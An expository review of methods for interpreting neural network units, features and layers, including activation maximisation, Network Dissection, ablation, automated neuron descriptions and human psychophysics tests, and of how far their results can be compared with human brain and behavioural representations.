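# Interpreting neural network activations in units, layers and whole networks, and how far the results can be compared with human representations

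## What would it take to compare a network's activations with a human representation?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of small calculations. These calculations depend on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are right. No one chooses what the intermediate results stand for, so interpretability researchers try to work it out. Psychologists and neuroscientists face a similar problem with people, who also form an internal representation of a photograph before they name it, remember it or compare it with another. Whether networks and people arrive at the same representations has been hard to determine, partly because most tools for looking inside a network do not work on a person.

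### Units, layers and activations

Take a small image classifier that sorts photographs into ten kinds of object, and give it a photograph of a bicycle, 32 pixels wide and 32 high. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the input is a list of 3,072 numbers. A unit in the first layer receives a patch of three by three pixels, which makes 27 numbers. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative:

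a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₇x₂₇ + b)

Here the x's are the pixel values, the w's are the weights, b is the constant and the output a is the unit's activation. If the weights are positive on the left of the patch and negative on the right, the activation is high when the left is bright and the right is dark, so the unit detects vertical edges.

The same 27 weights slide across the whole photograph and produce a map with one activation for each position. This map is called a channel, and researchers usually count it as a single unit because all its positions respond to the same pattern. The first layer of the small classifier might have 16 channels. The next layer takes those 16 maps as input and repeats the procedure, so its units can respond to combinations of edges, such as curves. Near the end, the network has a list of, say, 64 units instead of maps, and the output layer converts their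 activations into ten scores, one for each kind of object, with "bicycle" scoring highest if training went well.

A layer is the set of units that the network computes at the same step. If a layer has 64 units, its activations for a photograph form a vector, or a point in a space with 64 axes. This vector is the network's representation of the photograph at that layer. Sometimes a single unit corresponds to a recognisable property, but often a property corresponds to a direction in the space, which is a weighted mixture of many units. Researchers call such a direction a feature.

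Real networks are larger, but the same terms apply. VGG-16, an image classifier often compared with people, has 4,096 units in the layer before its output. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes a vector of activations for every token. A unit is one position in that vector. Anyone who has the weights of either kind of network can read every activation exactly, for as many inputs as the computer has time to process. They can also change one activation and rerun the rest of the network to see how the output changes.

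### What researchers measure in people

No instrument can directly measure a person's representation of, say, a bicycle, so what the literature calls a human representation is always inferred from some particular kind of data. In *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, a survey of work in cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning, Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) point out that researchers can in principle inspect a network's whole state but can learn about a brain's state only through measurement.

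Similarity judgements are the cheapest human data to collect. In an odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the least similar one. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, released 4.70 million of these choices, made by 12,340 people over pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. The instructions gave no criterion for the choice. Each choice carries little information, and the collection covers less than half a percent of the 1.06 billion possible triplets. It is still enough for a model to estimate how similar people find each pair of objects, and to infer 66 dimensions behind the choices. Each dimension is a property on which every object has a weight.

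These judgements don't show where or when anything happens in the brain. They are also pooled across people, who disagree enough that no model of the pooled data could predict much more than 68% of choices correctly. When the same person saw the same triplet twice, the corresponding ceiling was about 86%, although memory may have raised it because only 16 to 20 other triplets came between the repeats. So much of what looks like noise in the pooled data is probably real difference between individuals.

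Identical behaviour also cannot prove that two systems work the same way inside. Muttenthaler and colleagues give the analogy of two sorting algorithms that return the same sorted list by different steps. A difference in behaviour is more informative, because it implies that the systems differ either in their representations or in how they turn them into responses.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures the brain itself, giving one value for each small volume of tissue, called a voxel. Hebart and colleagues scanned three volunteers, who each saw 8,740 photographs over twelve sessions. They recorded the whole brain every 1.5 seconds, with voxels two millimetres on a side. The signal reflects neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood flow and blood oxygen. *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity* reports that these changes come a few seconds after the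 neural activity that causes them. The photographs appeared 4.5 seconds apart, so the responses to successive pictures overlapped, and a statistical model had to separate them to give each picture its own value in each voxel.

A voxel is far coarser than a unit. The finest human scans so far, by Knudsen, Lazarova and colleagues (2026) in *Bridging the gap with invasive imaging*, used an unusually strong magnet and voxels of 0.35 millimetres, each containing fewer than about 2,000 neurons. At the same density, a two-millimetre voxel would contain up to roughly 370,000. Guest and Love (2017), in *What the success of brain imaging implies about the neural code*, argue that fMRI can reveal something about representations only because the brain's code is smooth, meaning that similar stimuli produce similar patterns of activity and that neighbouring tissue behaves alike. Averaging then loses the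 detail of single neurons but preserves much of the similarity between patterns. In the earlier layers of deep networks, similar inputs also produce similar activations, but Guest and Love found that this stops being true in later layers, which are often the ones researchers want to compare with people.

Magnetoencephalography (MEG), by contrast, records the magnetic fields of brain activity from outside the head, which gives precise timing but a blurred location. Hebart and colleagues used 272-channel MEG to record four more volunteers.

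Only electrodes inside the brain can record single human neurons, and surgeons implant them for medical reasons. *Human neuron activity during an 83-minute movie from 2,286 neurons* describes recordings from 29 patients whose doctors were trying to locate the origin of their seizures. Wires 40 micrometres thick sampled the electrical signal 32,768 times a second. This gave high resolution in space and time, but only for about 80 neurons per patient, and clinical need alone determined where the wires went. Layard Horsfall, Toma and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically integrated, frameless human Neuropixels workflow*, tried one type of denser probe in six people during brain surgery in the United Kingdom, and noted that earlier reports came from only a few American centres.

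Even with a recording of every neuron, nobody would know which neuron should correspond to which unit. *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* notes that researchers usually model a single neuron's response as a weighted combination of many network units, and that the relation between a unit's tuning and a neuron's firing remains unsettled. Units therefore cannot be matched to neurons one by one, even in principle, without some further theory.

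### Understandable and human-like are different properties

Interpretability concerns whether people can understand what a unit, feature or dimension in a network responds to. Representational alignment concerns whether the network's representational structure, meaning how it arranges a set of inputs relative to one another, matches people's. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) merges the two when it describes mechanistic interpretability, the search for the particular units and pathways behind a behaviour, as the most fine-grained study of representational alignment. Its example concerns alignment. One would expect a model's activations for "bicycle" to be closer to those for "unicycle" than to those for "giraffe", and this could be true even if nobody could tell what any single unit responds to.

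Rotating a layer's activations can make its units harder to interpret without changing an alignment score based on similarities. Suppose a layer has three units, with activations (3, 0, 2) for a bicycle, (2, 0, 2) for a unicycle and (0, 4, 1) for a giraffe. An observer might reasonably label the first unit "wheels" and the second "animal". One common measure of similarity, the dot product, multiplies matching entries and adds the results. It gives 10 for bicycle and unicycle, and 2 for bicycle and giraffe. If we rotate all the points together around the origin so that each new axis mixes the old ones, the labels no longer fit. The dot products do not change, because (Rz₁)·(Rz₂) = z₁·z₂ for any vectors z₁ and z₂ and any rotation R, so any alignment score computed from them stays the same.

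A real network's dimensions can be easy to interpret and still differ from human ones in how much each matters. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, inferred dimensions from VGG-16 that people readily labelled with words such as "round", "green" and "stringy". But VGG-16 arranges objects differently from people because it relies heavily on colour and shape, while people's judgements depend mostly on what a thing is, such as food, an animal or a piece of furniture. The human dimensions of Hebart and colleagues also include a green one, but it matters less relative to the others.

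A label can also fit a dimension's strongest images and still mislead. One VGG-16 dimension looked like "animal" from its strongest images, but it was also high for cages and mesh, and very low for some animal pictures that scored high on the matching human dimension.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured interpretability and human likeness separately in six vision models. To test interpretability, they had participants study examples of a feature and then either click on the part of a new image where they expected it to respond or describe it in words. Models that agreed more with people about broad similarities, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, tended to have higher clicking scores (rank correlation 0.84). The scores showed no significant relation to agreement about fine distinctions, such as those between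 two species of butterfly, or to whether the model relied on the same regions of an image as people did. The correlation for broad similarities fell to 0.71 on a second dataset and was no longer significant, and with only six models, the study could have missed real relations with the other two measures. Still, the results suggest that interpretability goes with some kinds of human likeness and not others, so it is risky to infer one from the other.

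### The observation, and three requirements for a direct comparison

In the introduction to a paper first posted in June 2024 and published a year later, Mahner and colleagues note that methods for interpreting activations range from single units to entire layers, and that "a direct comparability to human representations has remained a key challenge". They explain in the discussion that the same methods typically cannot "be applied to understand human mental representations". This range doesn't include methods that trace a computation through a whole network, but the same problem seems to apply to them.

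Methods for interpreting networks need more data and access than brain scanning provides. To study a unit, a researcher can run a million photographs through the network and keep those that activate the unit most, use the network's derivatives to synthesise a picture that activates it even more, or set the unit to zero and observe the output. Colin and colleagues extracted features with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to express a layer's activations as a sum of a few features. They trained each one on at least 196 activation vectors from each of about 1.28 million photographs, or some 250 million vectors in all. Researchers cannot compute a brain's derivatives, and a volunteer who spends twelve sessions in a scanner provides data on fewer than nine thousand photographs, with one noisy value per voxel at a time.

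Methods for studying people transfer to networks more easily than the reverse. Psychologists have had to infer what goes on inside people from their behavior, and methods of that kind work well on other systems, as Muttenthaler and colleagues remark. Mahner and colleagues, for example, gave their network the same odd-one-out task as people. A direct comparison is therefore not ruled out, and three requirements for one seem reasonable: both systems should receive the same stimuli, both should be measured or analyzed in the same way, and the result should show in which respects they agree.

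Unless both systems are given the same stimuli, a difference between them may only reflect a difference between the pictures. Many interpretability results don't meet this condition, because they rest on images that researchers synthesised for one unit and never showed to people in a matching experiment. In practice, the stimuli don't always match exactly. The people whose choices Mahner and colleagues used judged one picture of each object, whereas the network processed 13 pictures of each. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe a method that doesn't need matched stimuli, because it works out which concepts in two systems correspond while it learns the mapping between them. But a method that finds the correspondence by looking for agreement is poorly suited to showing where the systems disagree.

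Researchers can seldom measure brains and networks in the same way, so they have to apply the same analysis to both instead. In an early comparison of monkey and human brains, researchers recorded the monkeys with electrodes and the people with fMRI. They then calculated the same kind of table from each, showing how much the response to each picture differed from the response to every other. This is the idea behind representational similarity analysis (RSA). Researchers can also make the network's data as coarse as the brain's. *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements* uses an image classifier called AlexNet in place of a brain, and simulates a scanner that converts its activations into artificial voxels, each a weighted average over neighbouring units. The right amount of blurring for a real person is unknown, so the simulation has to allow for a range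 of values. If the brain and network data go through different procedures and nobody corrects for it, an apparent disagreement may come from the procedures.

Requiring a comparison to state in which respects two representations agree is stricter than common practice. The general scheme that Muttenthaler and colleagues propose for such studies ends with a function that returns a single number. Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond Scalars* that such numbers obscure how two sets of representations agree. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*. A system may place a dog nearer to a cow than to a car because the dog and cow are alive, because they are natural, because of their size or because of their shape. A person and a network could produce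 the same ordering for different reasons and still receive a high score for agreement. To expose the difference, a comparison has to identify the property each of them uses and then find inputs that have one property without the other, such as the cages and mesh in the "animal" case.

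## What can be learned from a single unit?

A unit outputs one number for each input, so an obvious way to study it is to find the inputs that make the number large. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace modern work of this kind to 2014. That year, Zeiler and Fergus inspected the channels of an image classifier and found that early layers responded to edges and deeper ones to more complex patterns. Other researchers soon did the same with text and found units that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length.

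### The inputs that activate a unit most

The simplest procedure is to run a large collection of photographs through the network, sort them by the unit's activation and look at the top few. The researcher then guesses what these photographs have in common. The guess can easily be wrong, because a photograph contains many things. If the top images all show dogs on grass, the unit may respond to dogs, to fur, to grass or to some combination.

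Synthesising an image is meant to get around this. Erhan and colleagues introduced the idea in 2009, and *Feature Visualization* (2017) made it work well enough for wide use. The procedure starts from random noise. The network's derivatives give, for every pixel, how much a small change would raise the unit's activation, so the researcher nudges all the pixels in that direction and repeats:

x ← x + η · ∂a(x)/∂x

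Here x is the image, a(x) is the unit's activation and η is the step size. This method is gradient ascent, and applying it to a unit's activation is called activation maximisation. In principle, the final image contains only what raises the activation, without the things that happen to appear alongside it in photographs.

In practice, unconstrained gradient ascent produces fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly but has no recognisable content. Researchers therefore add constraints, such as penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, shifting and rotating the image slightly between steps so that only robust patterns survive, or restricting the search to images that a second, generative network can produce. Stronger constraints give more realistic pictures, but make it harder to tell how much of the picture came from the unit and how much from the constraint.

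A single synthesised image can also give too narrow a picture of what a unit responds to. One example in *Feature Visualization* looked like the top of a dog's head. When the procedure had to produce several different images for the same unit, some had no eyes, but they shared a fur-like texture. The unit also responded to a photograph of a spoon with a similar colour and texture, which supports the idea that it responds to the texture.

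Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that images produced by gradient ascent can be entirely misleading. They wired six units together so that the last one responded to feathers in photographs, but gradient ascent on it produced a picture of a doughnut. One unit was a small classifier that distinguished photographs from synthetic images, which is easy because the synthetic ones start as noise. Its output switched the circuit between a feather unit and a doughnut unit. When they altered every unit in the output layer this way, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a different network, they made gradient ascent produce nearly the same picture for all 512 units of one layer, with no change in accuracy.

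Ordinary networks contain no such trick, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified classifier. They synthesised an image for each output class, fed it back in and compared the activations at every layer with those for real photographs. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The synthesised images scored close to 0 for the first two thirds of the layers, meaning that a synthetic cat resembled a photographed cat about as little as a photographed aeroplane did. The similarity rose only in the last third. The researchers chose output units because it is known what those units should respond to, so the conclusion that units in the middle of a network behave the same way is still an inference.

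Two units could also reach their maximum on the same picture and their minimum on another, yet respond differently to almost every photograph in between. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing these two extremes cannot guarantee a correct prediction even of whether a new image's activation will be nearer the maximum or the minimum. The theorem rules out only a guarantee, and they still recommend synthesised images for forming hypotheses, as long as researchers check them against other evidence.

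### Matching units to labelled pixels

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the researcher's guess with a score. They assembled a collection of images whose pixels carry labels for nearly 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. For each unit, they found the activation that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the collection. They then enlarged the unit's activation map to the size of the image and counted every pixel above that threshold as active. The score for a concept is the overlap between active and labelled pixels, divided by all the pixels that are either active or labelled. This ratio is called intersection over union (IoU):

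IoU = |active ∩ labelled| / |active ∪ labelled|

Suppose a unit is active at 400 pixels, 600 pixels are labeled "dog", and 200 pixels are in both groups. The union is 400 + 600 − 200 = 800 pixels, so the IoU is 200/800 = 0.25. The real calculation adds up the intersection and the union over many images before dividing. The unit is given the label of its highest-scoring concept, and it counts as a detector if the score is above 0.04.

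That threshold is lenient. With the same 400 active and 600 labelled pixels, an overlap of 39 would be enough, so nine tenths of the active area could lie outside any dog. But a low score doesn't always mean a poor match. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) repeated the analysis on a VGG-16 trained to recognise scenes, but counted the top 1% of positions as active. A concept that covers 10% of all pixels then cannot score above 0.1, even if every active position falls inside it.

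One unit scored only 0.09 for "airplane", but a simple threshold on its activation distinguished airplanes from other objects in a separate set of photographs with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where chance is 50%. The network had learned the category even though its training labels named scenes, such as runways and hangars, and never airplanes.

People accepted most of the automatic labels for units in deeper layers. In the 2017 study, raters looked at the image patches that activated each unit most. Among units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of labels written by a person. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of those written by a person, partly because the collection had few words for simple patterns.

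Bau and colleagues tested whether any direction in a layer would match some concept, given how many concepts there are to choose from. They randomly rotated the activations of a 256-unit layer, as in the three-unit example of the bicycle, the unicycle and the giraffe, and scored the new axes as if they were units. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, so the original units match human concepts unusually well. The network's accuracy doesn't depend on this match, because a network that undoes the rotation at the next step classifies exactly as before.

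### Does the network need its selective units?

A unit can match a concept even if the rest of the network doesn't use the unit. To test whether it does, researchers ablate, or remove, the unit, usually by setting its activation to zero for every input, and measure how much worse the network performs.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used removal to ask whether the most selective units are the most important. They measured selectivity with an index modelled on those that neuroscientists use for single neurons:

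selectivity = (μ_max − μ_−max) / (μ_max + μ_−max)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_−max is its mean activation over all the other classes. A unit that averages 8 for bicycles and 2 for everything else has a selectivity index of (8 − 2)/(8 + 2) = 0.6. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to all classes and 1 if it responds to only one.

Morcos and colleagues removed units from three networks, trained on handwritten digits, on small photographs in ten classes and on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. If the networks relied mainly on selective units, removing those units should have done the most damage. For the digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. For the ten-class photographs it was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage than removing others, mostly because of the early layers.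 In the ImageNet network, selective units were no more important than the rest. They concluded that methods based on highly selective units, including activation maximisation, may be misleading.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, did nearly the same experiment but recorded the accuracy for each class separately. In a network trained on 365 kinds of place, they removed a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. The overall figure barely moved because a loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by only about 0.06 points. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing a more selective unit tended to cause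 a larger drop in the class it affected most.

Picking the worst of 365 classes will exaggerate the damage somewhat, since some classes lose accuracy by chance. But the classes that lost the most accuracy were usually the ones that the unit's top images would suggest. For example, removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. In both studies, removing one unit hardly affected average accuracy, so their results are compatible. Zhou and colleagues' design is better for finding out what a particular unit contributes.

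The 2020 study by Bau and colleagues found the same pattern for groups of units. The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four of the layer's 512 units lowered accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, close to chance, while accuracy over all 365 scene categories only fell from 53.3% to 52.6%. When they kept only those 20, the network still scored 77.7% on ski resorts.

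None of this establishes that a network has to develop selective units. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that removal only tests a network that learned with the unit in place, and that duplicate units can hide each other's importance. They changed the training instead, by adding the mean selectivity of all units to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification error − α · (mean selectivity)

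Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a parameter, α, that discourages selective units when it is negative and encourages them when it is positive. Discouraging selectivity made one network over 2% more accurate on its test images. Another lost no accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and only about 2% when it fell almost to zero. Encouraging selectivity made every network less accurate. Leavitt and Morcos also found that the selectivity had mostly not moved from single units to mixtures of units. Selectivity may still help a network to learn, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that it matters in the first passes through the training data.

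A network that has a bed unit uses it to recognise bedrooms, but another network could probably recognise them just as well without one.

### Units that respond to several unrelated things

Some units do not correspond to a single concept. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit that responded to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. Researchers call such units polysemantic. A common explanation is superposition, in which a layer encodes more features than it has units, so each unit helps encode several.

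All the methods so far can miss that a unit responds to more than one kind of thing. If cats activate a unit slightly more than cars do, the top images may all be cats. Gradient ascent usually finds only one peak unless the researcher asks for varied images. Network Dissection keeps only the best label for each unit.

The selectivity index can give a polysemantic unit a high score. Suppose a unit's mean activation is 9 for cats, 9 for trucks and 0 for each of the other eight classes. Then μ_max is 9, the mean over the other nine classes is 1, and the index is (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8. If there were 1,000 classes and the unit still responded only to cats and trucks, the index would be 0.998.

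### Descriptions written by language models

Language models have far too many units for people to inspect by hand. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to automate the work for GPT-2 XL, an older and much weaker OpenAI model. GPT-4 first received text excerpts with a unit's activation on each token, and wrote a short description of what the unit responds to. It then received only the description and some excerpts, and predicted the unit's activation on each token. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

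OpenAI generated and scored descriptions of all 307,200 units in GPT-2 XL. According to its summary, over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI notes that some units may be polysemantic and others may stand for something that people have no word for.

Even the highest-scoring descriptions were unreliable. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 units whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. They generated sentences containing words or phrases that fit each description, and searched a large text corpus for passages that activated the unit. On average, a unit activated for only 64% of the phrases that fit its description, and only 50% of the text that activated it fit the description. For example, a unit described as responding to "days of the week" activated on one sentence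 about Wednesday but not on one about Thursday.

The original score missed these errors because it came from only ten excerpts, five that activated the unit strongly and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a unit that responds to "2000" but has the description "2000 and 2001". Random excerpts will almost never contain "2001", so the description can get a perfect score even though it is wrong about half of what it covers.

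Huang and colleagues also tested whether the units do what the descriptions imply. A model that reads "The year after 2023 is" should continue with 2024. If the model relies on a unit to represent the year, replacing that unit's activation with its value for a different year should change the answer to match. They found no evidence that the units had this role.

A judge can also score well without using the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, re-examined 400 of the GPT-2 XL units. GPT-4's predictions using the descriptions had a correlation of 0.160 with the real activations, while a rule that used only the order of the excerpts in the file, where the five strongest came first, reached 0.227.

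A newer test has a similar flaw. A language model reads a description and an excerpt with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. Chen examined this test on 500 features from a sparse autoencoder, which *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) counts as units because they also give one number per token. The language models reached 83.8% balanced accuracy. A rule that only counted the marks reached 96.9%, because the test-building software put more marks on the wrong examples (3.6 on average) than on the right ones (1.9). That rule required knowing how many marks the wrong examples carried, but a version that didn't require this still reached 90.5%.

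A high score on its own is weak evidence that a description is good, but the descriptions still have some value. On excerpts without these clues, one model's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 when it had the right description and at 0.013 when it had a description of something else. Chen also found no proof that published rankings of features are wrong.

The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) lists several successors to the method of Bills and colleagues. Systems from 2026 try to fix particular weaknesses. For polysemantic units, *NeuronScope* (2026) has one language model draft a description and another split it into separate conditions. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) replaces the correlation with a judge, which chooses which of two descriptions better explains an excerpt that activates the unit.

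*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes small groups of units in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with public weights. A model writes each description from up to 100 examples, each with the top three next-token predictions before and after the group is removed. The description can therefore cover the group's effect on the output, which the 2023 method left out, as well as what activates the group.

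### Comparing a unit with a person

When researchers call a unit a "dog detector", the word "dog" comes from people, either through pixel labels, as in Network Dissection, or through a language model trained on human text, as in the automated methods. The label shows that the unit's activity overlaps with a human category, but not how people represent dogs. Two people could outline the same pixels and still disagree about whether a dog is more like a wolf or a cat.

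The choice of labels also limits what the method can find. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit will score badly if it responds to a concept missing from their collection, even one that people would understand. A unit that responds to something people have no concept for would also score badly. Network Dissection can therefore show where a network agrees with human categories, but it reveals little about how the network's own categories differ. The labels and the activations concern the same images but are different kinds of measurement, so the comparison fails the requirement that both systems undergo the same measurement or analysis. Automated descriptions might do better here, since Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) wrote similar ones for single neurons in monkeys in *Letting the neural code speak*.

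The selectivity index looks more promising, because it came from neuroscience and anyone who has recorded a neuron's responses to several categories can calculate it. Unfortunately, the verdict depends heavily on the choice of measure. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied several measures to the same units in the image classifier AlexNet, using 721,536 photographs. One unit responded to Monarch butterflies:

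| Measure | Result for the Monarch unit |
|---|---|
| Monarchs among the 60 images that activate it most | 98% |
| Selectivity index | 0.92 |
| Share of all Monarchs that those 60 images include | 5% |
| Other things among the images above the threshold that best separates Monarchs from the rest | over 99% |

Earlier researchers had called a unit an object detector if at least 75% of its top 60 images showed the same object. An AlexNet unit that responds to Monarch butterflies easily meets that standard, yet 72 of the 1,241 Monarch images didn't activate it at all. Gale and colleagues concluded that AlexNet has no object detectors in its hidden layers. They concluded much the same about the three units with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" in other networks, none of which met even the 75% standard. Synthesised images didn't help much either, since people consistently recognised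 an object in the images for fewer than 5% of the hidden units tested.

Their conclusion may be too harsh, because Monarchs made up less than 0.2% of the photographs. A unit that activated for every Monarch and only 1% of the other photographs would still produce about 7,200 false alarms against 1,241 hits. The figure of over 99% reflects how rare Monarchs are as well as how selective the unit is. Still, selectivity scores from a network and a brain should be compared only if both used the same measure and the same mix of images. Gale and colleagues add that neuroscientists disagree about how selective neurons in the cortex are, and that few have run experiments that would allow such a comparison.

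Even with a perfect measure, it would be unclear which units to compare. The numbering of units within a layer is arbitrary. If two units swap places and keep their connections, the network computes exactly the same outputs, so unit 142 in one network has no special relation to unit 142 in another. Labels don't determine which units correspond either, or whether any do. Bau and colleagues' project page shows three networks trained on the same scenes, each with at least two dog units. Those in VGG-16 have IoU scores of 0.205 and 0.112, and those in ResNet-152 have 0.216 and 0.193. Retraining can also change a unit's role within one network. A dog detector became a waterfall detector when the researchers retrained its network from objects to scenes.

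A network unit is harder to match to a neuron in a person's brain than to a unit in a second network. A researcher can search every unit of the second network for the closest match, but electrodes in a patient's brain record from so few neurons that, if none of them matches the unit, a matching neuron may still exist elsewhere in the brain.

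## How well do people understand what a unit or feature responds to?

Someone who understands what a unit responds to should be able to predict how it will react to a new image. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) was the first study to test such predictions for units in the middle of a network. Its method comes from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how people's judgements depend on what they see or hear.

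### Choosing between two images

On each trial, a participant sees nine images on one side of the screen that activate a unit strongly and nine on the other side that activate it weakly. Two new photographs appear in the middle, one from each end of the unit's activation range, and the participant picks the one they think activates the unit strongly. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. If all nine strong images contain stripes and the participant picks the striped photograph, they have learned something about what the unit responds to, even if they can't describe it.

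Borowski and colleagues tested whether images synthesised by gradient ascent help people understand units in GoogLeNet, an older image classifier. Ten participants chose correctly in 82% of trials when the examples of strong and weak activation were synthesised, and in 92% when they were ordinary photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. Without examples, participants were close to chance. In a second experiment with 23 people, experts did no better than beginners. When the only example was one strongly activating image, accuracy fell to 65% for synthesised images and 73% for photographs.

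Photographs had an advantage in this task, because the images to choose between were photographs too. The task also didn't test the main argument for synthesised images, that they isolate what causes the activation. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this by covering part of a photograph with a square. Participants saw two copies with the square in different places and chose the one that would activate the unit more. They were right 68% of the time with synthesised examples and 66 to 67% with simpler alternatives, such as photographs. With no examples they were still right 60% of the time, perhaps because the most important part of a photograph is often its most prominent object.

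### Larger networks and harder tests

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) found that units were no easier to understand in larger networks or in networks trained on more images. Larger networks might have been expected to help, since they have more units and less need to make one unit serve several features. The study ran the two-image task on 767 units from nine networks, which had between 6.8 million and 89 million weights and were trained on about one million to 400 million images. Over 1,900 people gave more than 130,000 responses, and about 76,000 of those responses passed the quality checks. People's accuracy with photographs was around 80% for every network, and slightly lower for the newest designs than for GoogLeNet. Networks whose decisions were more like people's were no easier to understand either.

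That 80% accuracy depended on using the most extreme images. For two networks, the researchers repeated the task with the same examples but less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthesised examples it was close to chance. Participants had evidently learned what activates a unit most strongly and much less about how it behaves otherwise, as one would expect from the theorem by Geirhos and colleagues.

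Testing people's understanding over a unit's whole range is expensive and makes human error matter more. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that online workers misjudge whether an image contains a concept about 13% of the time, even for clear concepts such as "lizard". At that rate, if 10 out of 1,000 images contained a lizard, workers would correctly mark about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 129 of the others. Oikarinen and colleagues reduced the problem by choosing the most informative images and combining several ratings of each, which cut the estimated cost of one large comparison from $108,000 to $720.

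Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a measure of image similarity whose developers had tuned it on human judgements. Let E₊ be the strong examples, E₋ the weak ones, and s(q, E) the average similarity between a new image q and a set of examples. The procedure calculates how much closer each new image is to the strong examples than to the weak ones, and turns the difference into a probability of choosing correctly:

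Δ(q) = s(q, E₊) − s(q, E₋)

p = σ(α · [Δ(q₊) − Δ(q₋)])

Here q₊ is the new image that activates the unit strongly, q₋ is the new image that activates it weakly, σ is a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1, and α is a constant fitted to a small share of the human data. If q₊ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong examples and 0.3 to the weak ones, its Δ is 0.3. If q₋ has similarities of 0.35 and 0.4, its Δ is −0.05. The procedure then favours the right answer, because q₊ has the larger Δ.

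Averaged over 20 such tasks per unit, the score had a correlation of 0.98 with the human results for whole networks and 0.80 for single units. Noise in the human data limited the highest possible correlation for single units to about 0.82. The researchers also used the score to predict which units in two networks would be easiest and hardest, and 236 new participants did best on the units predicted to be easiest and worst on those predicted to be hardest.

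Automation let the researchers score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Network averages ranged only from 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet highest, and more accurate networks tended to score lower (correlation about −0.5). In one network followed through training, the score rose steeply during the first pass through the data, then declined as accuracy improved. The researchers suspect that simple detectors for colours and shapes form first and later give way to complex ones.

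If a similarity measure can replace the participants, the task probably tests little more than whether the images that activate a unit most strongly look alike. *Local vs distributed representations*, a 2024 paper on the same task, calls the result "visual coherence" and describes it as only a loose proxy for interpretability.

### Single units against learned features

*Local vs distributed representations* (2024) also compares single units with features learned from a layer. The researchers took 80 units of the classifier ResNet-50 and found the 300 photographs that activated each one most. They broke down the layer's activations for those photographs into a few recurring patterns, the learned features, and tested the one that most often dominated. Across three experiments, with 393 participants analysed, people did better with the learned features than with the units, especially in deep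 layers. Removing a learned feature also changed the network's output more than removing a unit, except in one part of the network.

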